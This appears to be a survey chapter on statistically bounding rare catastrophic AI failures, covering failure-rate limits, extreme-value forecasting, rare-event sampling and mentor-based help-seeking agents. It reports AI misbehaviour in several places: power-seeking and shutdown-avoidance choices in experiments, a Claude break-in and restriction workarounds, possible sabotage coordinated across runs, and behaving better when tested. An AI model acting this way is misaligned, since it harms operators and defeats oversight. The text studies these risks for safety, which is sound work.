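(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

When n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes how doctors use it for surgical complications that have not yet occurred.

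Supporting a failure-rate limit of one in a million takes about three million failure-free tests, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a limit of one in a billion takes about three billion. A rate of one in 100 million would keep the total risk over a million actions below 1%, and supporting that limit takes about 300 million failure-free tests.

Current safety benchmarks are much smaller. Kaur (2026) examined eight of them in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and a model that passes all of them has an upper limit of one in 174 on its failure rate. The largest of the eight has 2,100 prompts and gives a limit of one in 701. A model that fails once in 100,000 prompts would have a 97.9% chance of passing all 2,100. Kaur argues that such benchmarks are still useful for common harms,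 since 299 prompts without a failure are enough to put the rate below 1%.

These figures assume independent tests, but benchmarks often contain many variations on one prompt. If prompts come in groups of m and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, n prompts give roughly as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, three million prompts are equivalent to about 880,000 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to 3.4 in a million. Repeating the same prompt raises a similar problem. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) treats repeated answers as independent trials but warns that correlation would make the estimates look too certain.

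A reported failure rate of 0% also means little without the number of tests and a definition of a test. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares such reports from several AI developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks and gave the model 30 attempts at each.

Developers can run fewer tests by proving that some failures are impossible. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* applies this approach to ordinary software, proving most of a program correct and sampling only the remainder. Suppose an agent's permissions guarantee that only its irreversible actions, 0.8% of the total, could be catastrophic. The developer then needs about 24,000 failure-free tests of irreversible actions, instead of three million tests of all actions, to bound the overall catastrophe rate at one in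 a million.

Tests that better distinguish dangerous models from acceptable ones also help. Kaur considers an expert attack that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the attack fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If a dangerous model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on one in 2,000, getting the same evidence from fixed prompts would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure. But the developer has to know both of the attack's success rates, and measuring the 90% requires a model already known to be dangerous.

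### Forecasts from the riskiest queries

A pass or a fail is a crude measurement, because a query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the next attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a new answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast what will happen with many more queries.

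Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. In a test of 1,000 queries, Q(100) marks off the top ten and Q(1,000) is roughly the highest value. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They assume that the highest scores follow a pattern common in extreme value theory, in which the share of queries above a score falls exponentially as the score rises. If ψ(n) is the score for Q(n), then

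ln(1/n) = aψ(n) + b, so ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a,

where a is negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, calculate ψ(n) for a larger n, and convert it back with Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

The formula implies that each tenfold increase in n multiplies the logarithm of Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose that Q(100) is 10⁻⁸ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, so it should be 4.5 for 10,000 queries and about 3.4 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the behaviour about once in 2,400 answers, although the riskiest query in the test did so only once in a million. Extrapolation magnifies small errors in the estimates. If Q(1,000) were 4 × 10⁻⁷ instead, the forecast would be about once in 12,500 answers.

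Jones and colleagues tested these forecasts on two kinds of behaviour. For misuse, an AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals or biological agents. The main experiments measured the probability that a Claude model would reply with a particular harmful sentence, or with a key word in it. They could calculate this probability without generating any answers. For misaligned actions, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of background instructions and multiple-choice questions. Some answers involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's weights elsewhere.

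The table shows the factor by which forecasts were typically wrong, converted from average errors on a logarithmic scale. The simpler method in the last column fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of focusing on the highest ones.

| What they forecast | Extreme-value forecast | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 47 | 235 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a chosen probability | 6 | 4,500 |
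| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful answer | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned actions: share of instructions that cause one | 11 | 13,000 |

For the riskiest misuse query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and the other 28% were off by more than that. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 queries considerably reduced the typical error for the riskiest query.

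A factor of 47 matters a lot when the acceptable risk is one in 100 million. The experiments also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while a developer who tests 1,000 queries before a deployment of billions would have to extrapolate much further. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to continue but could not check it at that scale.

### Sampling failures more efficiently

The forecasts need accurate elicitation probabilities. A model can phrase a harmful answer in many ways, so the probability of one fixed sentence is a poor substitute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to create an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers. They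 then sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each one by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the unsafe version's probability.

For example, suppose 250 of 500 sampled answers are harmful, and the original model was 5,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimate is 250/(500 × 5,000), or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would have had a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers. In experiments on models with up to about 14 billion parameters, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

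Angell and colleagues also found that testing only one answer per request misses many failures. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, choosing the most likely word at each step. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Harmless-looking changes in wording could also make a model much more likely to comply. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of complying was below one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of 25 rewordings.

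Still rarer events require another approach. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate the chance that a random input makes a particular token, a word or piece of a word, the model's top choice for what comes next. They use multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. An event with a probability of one in a billion, for instance, could consist of nine steps that each have a one in ten chance of following the last. Their version works as follows:

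1. Generate a population of activations that resemble those from random inputs, and score each by how close the token is to being the top choice.
2. Discard the lowest-scoring activations and record the share that remains.
3. Copy the survivors and change them at random, rejecting any change that takes a score back below the threshold.
4. Repeat until the token is the top choice, then multiply the recorded shares together.

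Judging such estimates requires a suitable scoring rule. Squared error barely penalises an estimate of zero for a probability of one in a billion, the same weakness that made the always-zero forecaster look well calibrated. Logarithmic error has the opposite problem, because it is infinite for an estimate of zero. For a true probability q and an estimate p, Parulekar and Liu use

loss = ∫ from q to p of (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt.

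The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p is zero, and the constant α sets how heavily the loss penalises underestimates. If ε is negligible, a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate have equal losses at α = 1.5, but at α = 2 the underestimate has nearly five times the loss. Multiplying each loss by q^(α−2) allows comparison between events of different rarity, because the same relative error then counts about equally at every scale.

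The tests covered tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, using reference values from about 4.3 billion random inputs. On a logarithmic scale, splitting had a lower average squared error than the best earlier method. But the earlier method tends to overestimate, so it did better when the scoring rule heavily penalised underestimates. Overestimating may be the safer error when a failure would be catastrophic. Errors also varied widely between tokens, and the reference values were themselves rough. For a token with a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four examples, which gives a relative error of 48%.

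The models had only one to four layers, and the event was a single token. Parulekar and Liu describe the results as estimates, not certified limits on harm, and they have not tested the method on large models or complete answers.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a related idea to complete answers. They start many answers at once and pause at intervals to group the unfinished texts by how likely they seem to end in failure. They copy texts from the groups that seem more likely to fail and drop some from crowded groups, adjusting the texts' weights so that each group's total stays the same. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the answers that fail.

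Suppose that 1,000 unfinished answers each have a weight of 0.001 and ten of them seem to be turning toxic. The method might replace those ten with 500 copies, each with a weight of 0.00002, and reduce the other 990 to 500. If five of the first 500 end up toxic and none of the others do, the estimated rate of toxic answers is five times 0.00002, or one in 10,000. The weights compensate for the copying, so the estimate is correct on average even if the method sorts the answers poorly, but poor sorting makes individual estimates less reliable.

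In one test, about 1.24 in 100,000 stories written by a small model turned toxic, based on roughly a million direct samples. The best version of the method gave an average of 1.25 in 100,000 over 40 runs, but those runs used about 570,000 samples in total, and the spread between single runs was larger than the estimate itself. The method was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, though a version that grouped texts only by their current toxicity was less efficient than direct sampling.

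On Llama 3.1 8B, the method's average estimates were within 14% to 26% of direct sampling for three categories of harmful request. The true rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, far above the level relevant to catastrophes.

Weighted sampling lets developers reuse the answers if they later broaden their definition of failure. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold so that about seven times as many stories counted as toxic, estimates from the better versions of their method stayed within about 2% of those from direct sampling. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was wrong by 58%, because the method had concentrated on failures under the original definition.

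### How long until the first unsafe answer

A developer may also want to know how many times a prompt can be used before it produces an unsafe answer. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Freidkin and colleagues, 2025) calculates a lower bound on the number of answers up to and including the first unsafe one. If each answer to a prompt has a one in 10,000 chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in the first 1,050 is about 10%, so a correct lower bound with 90% confidence for that prompt would be about 1,050.

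Since nobody knows the true probabilities, Davidov and colleagues train a model to predict the bound from the text of the prompt. They correct its predictions on a separate set of prompts, in much the same way as split conformal prediction. Testing every prompt until it fails would take too long, so they test a random selection up to a limit and give more weight to prompts that were less likely to be selected. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the bound then holds for a share of new prompts of at least

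1 − α − √((2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ)/n),

where n is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest weight.

In a test with Llama 3.2 1B and a 90% target, the bounds held for close to 90% of prompts, whatever the sampling budget. With about 19,900 calibration prompts, γ = 2 and δ = 5%, the formula guarantees about 86%. This four-point gap is acceptable when the target miss rate is 10%, but not when it is 0.1%. Shrinking the gap to 0.1 points would take about 39 million prompts.

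The guarantee is a form of marginal coverage, so the prompts whose bounds fail could include the most dangerous ones. Davidov and colleagues warn that an operator cannot select the prompts with the highest bounds and assume the guarantee holds for that group.

### Which assumptions long-run coverage avoids

Direct estimates depend on conditions that ACI and similar controllers do not need, but those methods have requirements of their own.

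| Assumption | Clean tests | Forecasts from the riskiest queries | ACI and similar controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test inputs resemble those in deployment | Yes | Yes | No |
| The pattern in the tail continues beyond the data | No | Yes | No |
| Someone can define and recognise a failure | Yes, in tests | Yes, in tests | Yes, during deployment |
| A safe fallback action is always available | No | No | Yes |

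The most serious weakness of testing is that it needs realistic inputs. Kaur points out that without some link between test and deployment inputs, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment. Failures could occur only on a kind of input that is common in use but almost never appears in the test. When Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Real attacks might resemble the benchmarks more closely than those queries did, but there was no large public collection of such attacks to check.

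The model's behaviour also has to stay the same. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in deployment, and millions of tests without a failure would not reveal the difference. Attackers may keep rewording their requests, and the jump from below one in a million to 19% shows how much they could gain by doing so. ACI's limit on the number of misses holds in all these situations, as long as the operator learns of each miss.

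Failures that nobody recognises go uncounted under either approach. Most of the language-model experiments relied on automated judges, and Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned system might cause harm that a judge fails to detect. Testers can at least stage a scenario and inspect everything the agent did, while an operator may not find out for weeks that a live agent broke into a system. Tests can also reveal a catastrophic failure before it does harm, whereas ACI becomes more conservative only after a miss.

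## When average performance is enough, and when an AI must ask for help

A limit on the average miss rate is enough if no single miss matters much. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this idea precise as the low-stakes condition, which holds when any small number of decisions can do only a little damage. People then care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

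### Harm before the next correction

The condition involves two quantities. The first, ρ, is the largest difference in expected value that one decision can make if the system decides well afterwards, so it includes lasting consequences. The second, k, is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining can respond to a mistake. The system can do at most roughly ρk damage before a correction.

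Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) build on this condition in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They write that, with a perfect training objective, a system's total value over T decisions can stay within order ρk√T of what a well-behaved system would achieve.

The argument uses another telescoping sum. The gap at each step is the difference in loss between the system's decision and a good one, assuming good decisions afterwards in both cases. These gaps add up to the total loss. Standard online learning methods keep such a sum to order √T if the loss function is convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl. Neural networks do not have convex loss functions, so it is reasonable to hope that the bound holds for them, but this has not been proven.

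In the running example √T is 1,000. The table works out the bound for three cases, leaving out constant factors.

| Largest harm from one decision (ρ) | Delay in decisions (k) | Bound on total loss | Average per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10 | $10,000 | $0.01 |
| $1 | 1,000 | $1 million | $1 |
| $10 million | 10 | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The first case is clearly low-stakes. In the second case, the bound equals the loss from making the worst possible decision every time, so it guarantees nothing. This happens whenever k reaches √T, however small ρ is. If the million actions take a year, the operator has about nine hours to correct a mistake before the bound becomes useless.

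In the third case, the agent could do $100 million of damage before the first correction. The average loss per action, ρk/√T, shrinks as the deployment gets longer, but it would take 10²⁰ actions to fall to one cent.

Real training objectives are also imperfect. If the system still makes mistakes in a share ε′ of cases after training, Buhl and colleagues add a term of order ρε′T. With ε′ = 0.1%, this term comes to the cost of 1,000 of the worst mistakes, which is $1,000 when ρ is $1 and $10 billion when ρ is $10 million.

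### The best case for averages

Average guarantees are most convincing when actions are reversible, corrections are fast, and serious harm takes many steps that people can observe. Buhl and colleagues describe a setting designed to have these properties, in which an AI agent does research inside a datacentre with no outside connection. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

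The developers train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right and a judge decides who wins. Training continues during deployment, so the agent cannot drift far before training corrects it. A separate checker debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

The safety argument is that sabotaging the research would require some minimum number of bad actions, and that the agent's error rate is too low to produce that many in one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. The chance of ten or more in one run is about one in 9 million.

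However, a deceptive agent would not spread its bad actions at random. Over 1,000 runs, an average error rate of 0.1% permits 1,000 bad actions, enough to sabotage 100 runs. Buhl and colleagues rely on frequent retraining and resets to prevent an agent from coordinating across runs, but acknowledge that it might do so anyway or interfere with the resets. They also say the overall argument is not strong with current techniques and fails in high-stakes settings.

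Much of what agents do today may be low-stakes. Few of the actions Anthropic sampled appeared irreversible, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. The company warned that such averages can hide riskier deployments and that a single error can have significant consequences.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes more recent mistakes with minimal real-world impact. In some cases Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and in others it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. These mild outcomes do not establish that ρ is small, because the same behaviour could do far more damage on a different system.

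Correction can also be slow. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude's January break-in came to light only in August. If the actions in the running example were spread evenly over a year, a seven-month delay would make k about 580,000, far above the limit of 1,000. After the break-in came to light, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or worse severity. That is evidence that such break-ins were rare, but it does not shorten the delay for this one.

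### Harm in many small steps

Low-stakes decisions may still add up to a high-stakes outcome. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any large change would take thousands of small steps. AI systems could still cause serious trouble there if people did not understand what the systems were doing. The situation would deteriorate gradually, and nobody would know which steps to reverse.

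Fast retraining does not solve this problem, because it corrects only the mistakes that the overseers recognise. The bound of order ρk√T assumes that they can judge the value of each decision.

Suppose a catastrophe in the running example requires 1,000 small harmful actions. The 0.1% target then allows enough misses to complete one catastrophe. If reviewers consider each step harmless, they record no misses, and an adaptive monitor gradually becomes less cautious.

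An agent could accumulate power in this way. The written principles for an AI model in *SIGMA* (2026) include a warning that a series of acquisitions can lead to catastrophe even when none looks dangerous alone. Accidents can build up too. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes agents that make an unverified assumption early in a task and base all their later steps on it. An early irreversible action can then limit which corrections are still possible.

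Buhl and colleagues likewise worry about research papers whose errors are harmless individually but harmful together. Debating each claim might miss the problem. An operator who relies on harm building up gradually therefore needs a way to judge the accumulated effect as well as each step.

### Rehearsing catastrophes

When a single decision can be catastrophic, one option is to let the system fail before deployment. Christiano modelled this in 2016. An agent goes through a series of episodes, each producing a transcript of what it observed and did. An oracle, such as a human reviewer, can judge whether any transcript is catastrophic. During training, the agent's developers can show the oracle as many transcripts as they like, including imaginary ones. During a real episode there is no time to consult it, and a single catastrophe counts as failure.

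The oracle labels a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in response to plausible observations, because some environments produce a disaster whatever the agent does. Under the model's assumptions, at least one policy never makes a catastrophic decision, and the agent should earn about as much reward as the best such policy.

The model permits failures in training because they do no real damage and provide the examples that the agent needs. With unlimited access to the oracle, the developers could proceed as follows before each episode:

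1. Search every possible environment for one in which the agent causes a catastrophe.
2. If there is one, add the transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, retrain, and search again.
3. If there is none, start the real episode.

The process ends if the agent learns competently from its failures, but the search is far too large to carry out. Even 100 yes-or-no observations can form about 10³⁰ different sequences. A practical substitute is adversarial training, in which a second AI system tries to construct situations that make the agent fail. The agent may start the real episode once the second system has failed to do this a set number of times in a row.

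This is safe only if the opponent exposes failures at least as well as real-world conditions do. The oracle must also recognise catastrophes. A capable agent might take a disastrous action that looks harmless to a human, so the oracle might have to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the agent.

### Asking before acting

Plaut and colleagues study an agent that has no such rehearsal but can ask a mentor for help during deployment. In each round, the agent sees an input and either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action. If the agent were a monitor, the input would be a proposed action and its context, and the mentor could be an expert who decides whether to allow the action. Skalse and colleagues' method also requests labels, but only to maintain average coverage.

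The agent's score is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, and its regret is the mentor's score minus the agent's. If the mentor would have a 99% chance of getting through a million rounds safely and the agent has a 95% chance, the regret is 4 percentage points.

Plaut and colleagues want this total regret to approach zero as deployments get longer, while the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help also approaches zero. Ordinary online learning requires only sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Vanishing total regret means that an agent facing a longer deployment must use more cautious settings from the start, not that the danger falls as one deployment goes on.

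The agent never learns how risky its actions were, since a safe outcome does not reveal how likely a disaster was. It must therefore apply the mentor's advice on one input to others. Plaut and colleagues represent inputs as points in space and assume "local generalization". Suppose the mentor would take action a for input x and action b for input x′. Then, for input x,

|chance of safety with a − chance of safety with b| ≤ L × distance between x and x′,

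where L is a constant. With L = 0.01 and a distance of 0.02, advice borrowed from x′ adds a risk of at most one in 5,000.

### Why occasional questions can fail

Even with this assumption, asking for help only rarely is not safe in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks approaches zero, its worst-case expected regret approaches 100%. This means the agent could be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would be certain to avoid. The result holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

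The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, but which one is safe varies unpredictably between sections. The risky action is most dangerous in the middle of a section and harmless at its edges, which keeps the changes gradual enough to satisfy local generalization. Asking about one section gives no information about the others.

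With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections never receive a question. The agent therefore has to guess in about 900,000 rounds, and it wrongly chooses the risky action in about half of them. Each wrong choice has an average risk of catastrophe of only one in 40,000, but across about 450,000 wrong choices, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about one in 77,000.

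The number of sections has to be chosen carefully. If there were only 1,000, the agent could ask about each one. With a million, local generalization would limit the risk of catastrophe from each wrong choice to one in 2 million, so even an agent that always chose wrongly would have at least a 61% chance of avoiding it.

### When the mentor's policy is learnable

The example works because the mentor's policy has no pattern from one section to the next. Plaut and colleagues' positive theorem requires the policy to belong to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn if it saw the correct action every round. If an adversary picks the inputs, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner before the learner identifies the right policy.

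Some simple classes fail this test. Suppose the mentor blocks every payment above a threshold that could be any number in a range. An adversary can always choose another payment in the interval where the threshold might still lie, so the number of mistakes has no limit. For such classes, a finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs cannot concentrate too heavily in a small region.

The algorithm starts with a list of policies that approximates the whole class and gives each one equal weight. Each round then has three steps:

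1. With a fixed probability, ask the mentor, and reduce the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. Otherwise, pick a policy at random, favouring those with more weight, and see which action it recommends.
3. Look for a sufficiently similar input for which the mentor's advice was that same action. If there is one, take the action. If not, ask the mentor.

The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity check ensures that each one adds a risk of at most L times the permitted distance. Total regret is therefore roughly that amount multiplied by the number of mistakes. By requiring closer matches in longer deployments, the algorithm makes both its regret and its rate of questions approach zero.

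The convergence is slow if describing an input takes many numbers (dimensions). The table shows how the bounds for a million rounds depend on the number of dimensions. It leaves out constants and logarithms, which can make the bounds considerably larger.

| Dimensions | Regret | Questions to the mentor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 970,000 |

With one-dimensional inputs, the algorithm asks for help at random in 10% of rounds and accepts a match only within a distance of 0.0001. With ten dimensions, reducing the regret term to 0.01 would take 10⁴² rounds. Modern AI systems typically represent their inputs with hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the theorem guarantees little for a million-action deployment unless the danger can be described with far fewer numbers.

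The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. If each of the mentor's actions has a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, an agent with no regret still has a 63% chance of causing one over a million actions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the task.

### Environments that cannot be reset

An agent that avoids catastrophe may still accomplish nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards in an environment where some actions have permanent effects. It illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two actions, one leading to "Heaven", with high rewards forever, and the other to "Hell", with low rewards forever. Without help or prior knowledge, the agent cannot tell which is which.

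The extension compares the rewards that the mentor and the agent would each earn if they started from the same place and followed their own paths. An agent that deletes a database on the first day is therefore compared with a mentor that still has one. If each round in Heaven is worth 1 and each round in Hell is worth 0, choosing Hell at the start gives a regret of almost T. Sublinear regret therefore implies that the chance of such an early mistake approaches zero.

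The proof builds the algorithm in stages. It first takes a learner that sees the correct action every round and adapts it to see the action only when it asks. Adding a similarity check like the one above then turns the learner into an agent that avoids catastrophe. Finally, the proof shows that any agent with a general guarantee of this kind also earns nearly as much as the mentor. If its regret for avoiding catastrophe, summed over all rounds, is at most R, its reward falls short of the mentor's by at most (T + 1)R.

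The number of questions and the lost reward both grow more slowly than T, but again only slightly. With ten dimensions and a million rounds, each bound is about 530,000, ignoring constants, so the agent could ask for help in about half of all rounds and still lose about half the reward. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of similarity, and the paper says the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

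### Failures that look familiar

Similarity depends on how the agent describes its inputs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives the example of two spots on X-rays, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which would normally carry about the same cancer risk. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description based only on width would violate local generalization, and the agent would need a description that placed the two spots far apart.

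An experiment with a video game suggests that an agent's own internal description may not be good enough. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on levels of the game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running right. It had learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. A second agent, trained on the test levels, served as the mentor.

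The researchers first let the agent ask for help when it was uncertain about its next action. All five measures of uncertainty improved its results, but it mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. An anomaly detector did somewhat better. Asking at random times clearly beat the measures of uncertainty and did about as well as the detector.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two systems directly on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. One received the raw image, and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The other received only the agent's internal representation, and asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was not. The second system had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was, probably because the agent's internal representation did not include the coin.

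For such an agent, a level with the coin in a new place looks much like a familiar one, so a similarity check would allow the old behaviour. The mathematical assumption might hold for some better description of the game, but the agent could not use that description to measure distances. This was a small agent in a simple game, and current AI models may represent their surroundings in more detail. But an attacker would look for a dangerous request that the system represents as an ordinary one.

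Some deployed agents ask for help without such an algorithm. Anthropic found that its coding agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests some awareness of its own uncertainty. The company cautioned that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. Simple tasks can also be dangerous, since a single short command can delete the wrong database.

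### Treating novelty as danger

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces distance with a different measure of novelty. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. Long experience of good rewards makes it confident in familiar situations. In a new situation, it cannot rule out a huge loss, so its expected reward falls. If the expected reward drops below a fixed level, the agent hands control to a mentor.

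For example, if the agent assigns probability q to receiving −L forever, its expected reward is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. With L = 999 and a handover level of −1, a probability of 0.2% is enough for the agent to call the mentor.

A moment counts as novel if a short computer program could pick it out, such as a program that stops the first time anyone deletes a backup. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that for any event with a sufficiently short description, the agent's own reward-seeking policy never causes the event before a mentor has done so. Nobody has to list these events in advance. But each additional bit in an event's description doubles the required L, and a larger L makes the agent more conservative.

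The agent also avoids harmless new actions, including useful ones that no mentor has tried. It cannot run on any real computer, because its beliefs cover every computable environment. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks could approximate it, but they have not tested this.

### What each method assumes

Mentor-based methods can aim to prevent the first catastrophe, but they need stronger assumptions than ACI does. ACI cannot aim to prevent it unless it blocks everything at first. The table compares ACI with the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues.

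| | ACI and similar controllers | Asking a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| What the guarantee limits | Long-run share of misses | Total added chance of catastrophe, compared with the mentor |
| What the system must learn | Whether each decision was a miss | The mentor's action, whenever it asks |
| When it learns this | After acting | Before acting |
| What must be safe | A fallback action | The mentor's actions |
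| How cases must be related | No requirement | Advice must carry over to similar inputs |
| What it must know about good decisions | Nothing | A learnable class that contains the mentor's policy |

An operator can partly check ACI's assumptions by auditing a random sample of decisions and testing the fallback action. Local generalization is harder to check, because it has to hold for dangerous inputs that nobody has seen. The operator can test whether a system asks for help with known kinds of danger, but passing those tests doesn't guarantee that it will ask for help with new ones. The CoinRun agent passed every level of its training even though it ignored the coin.
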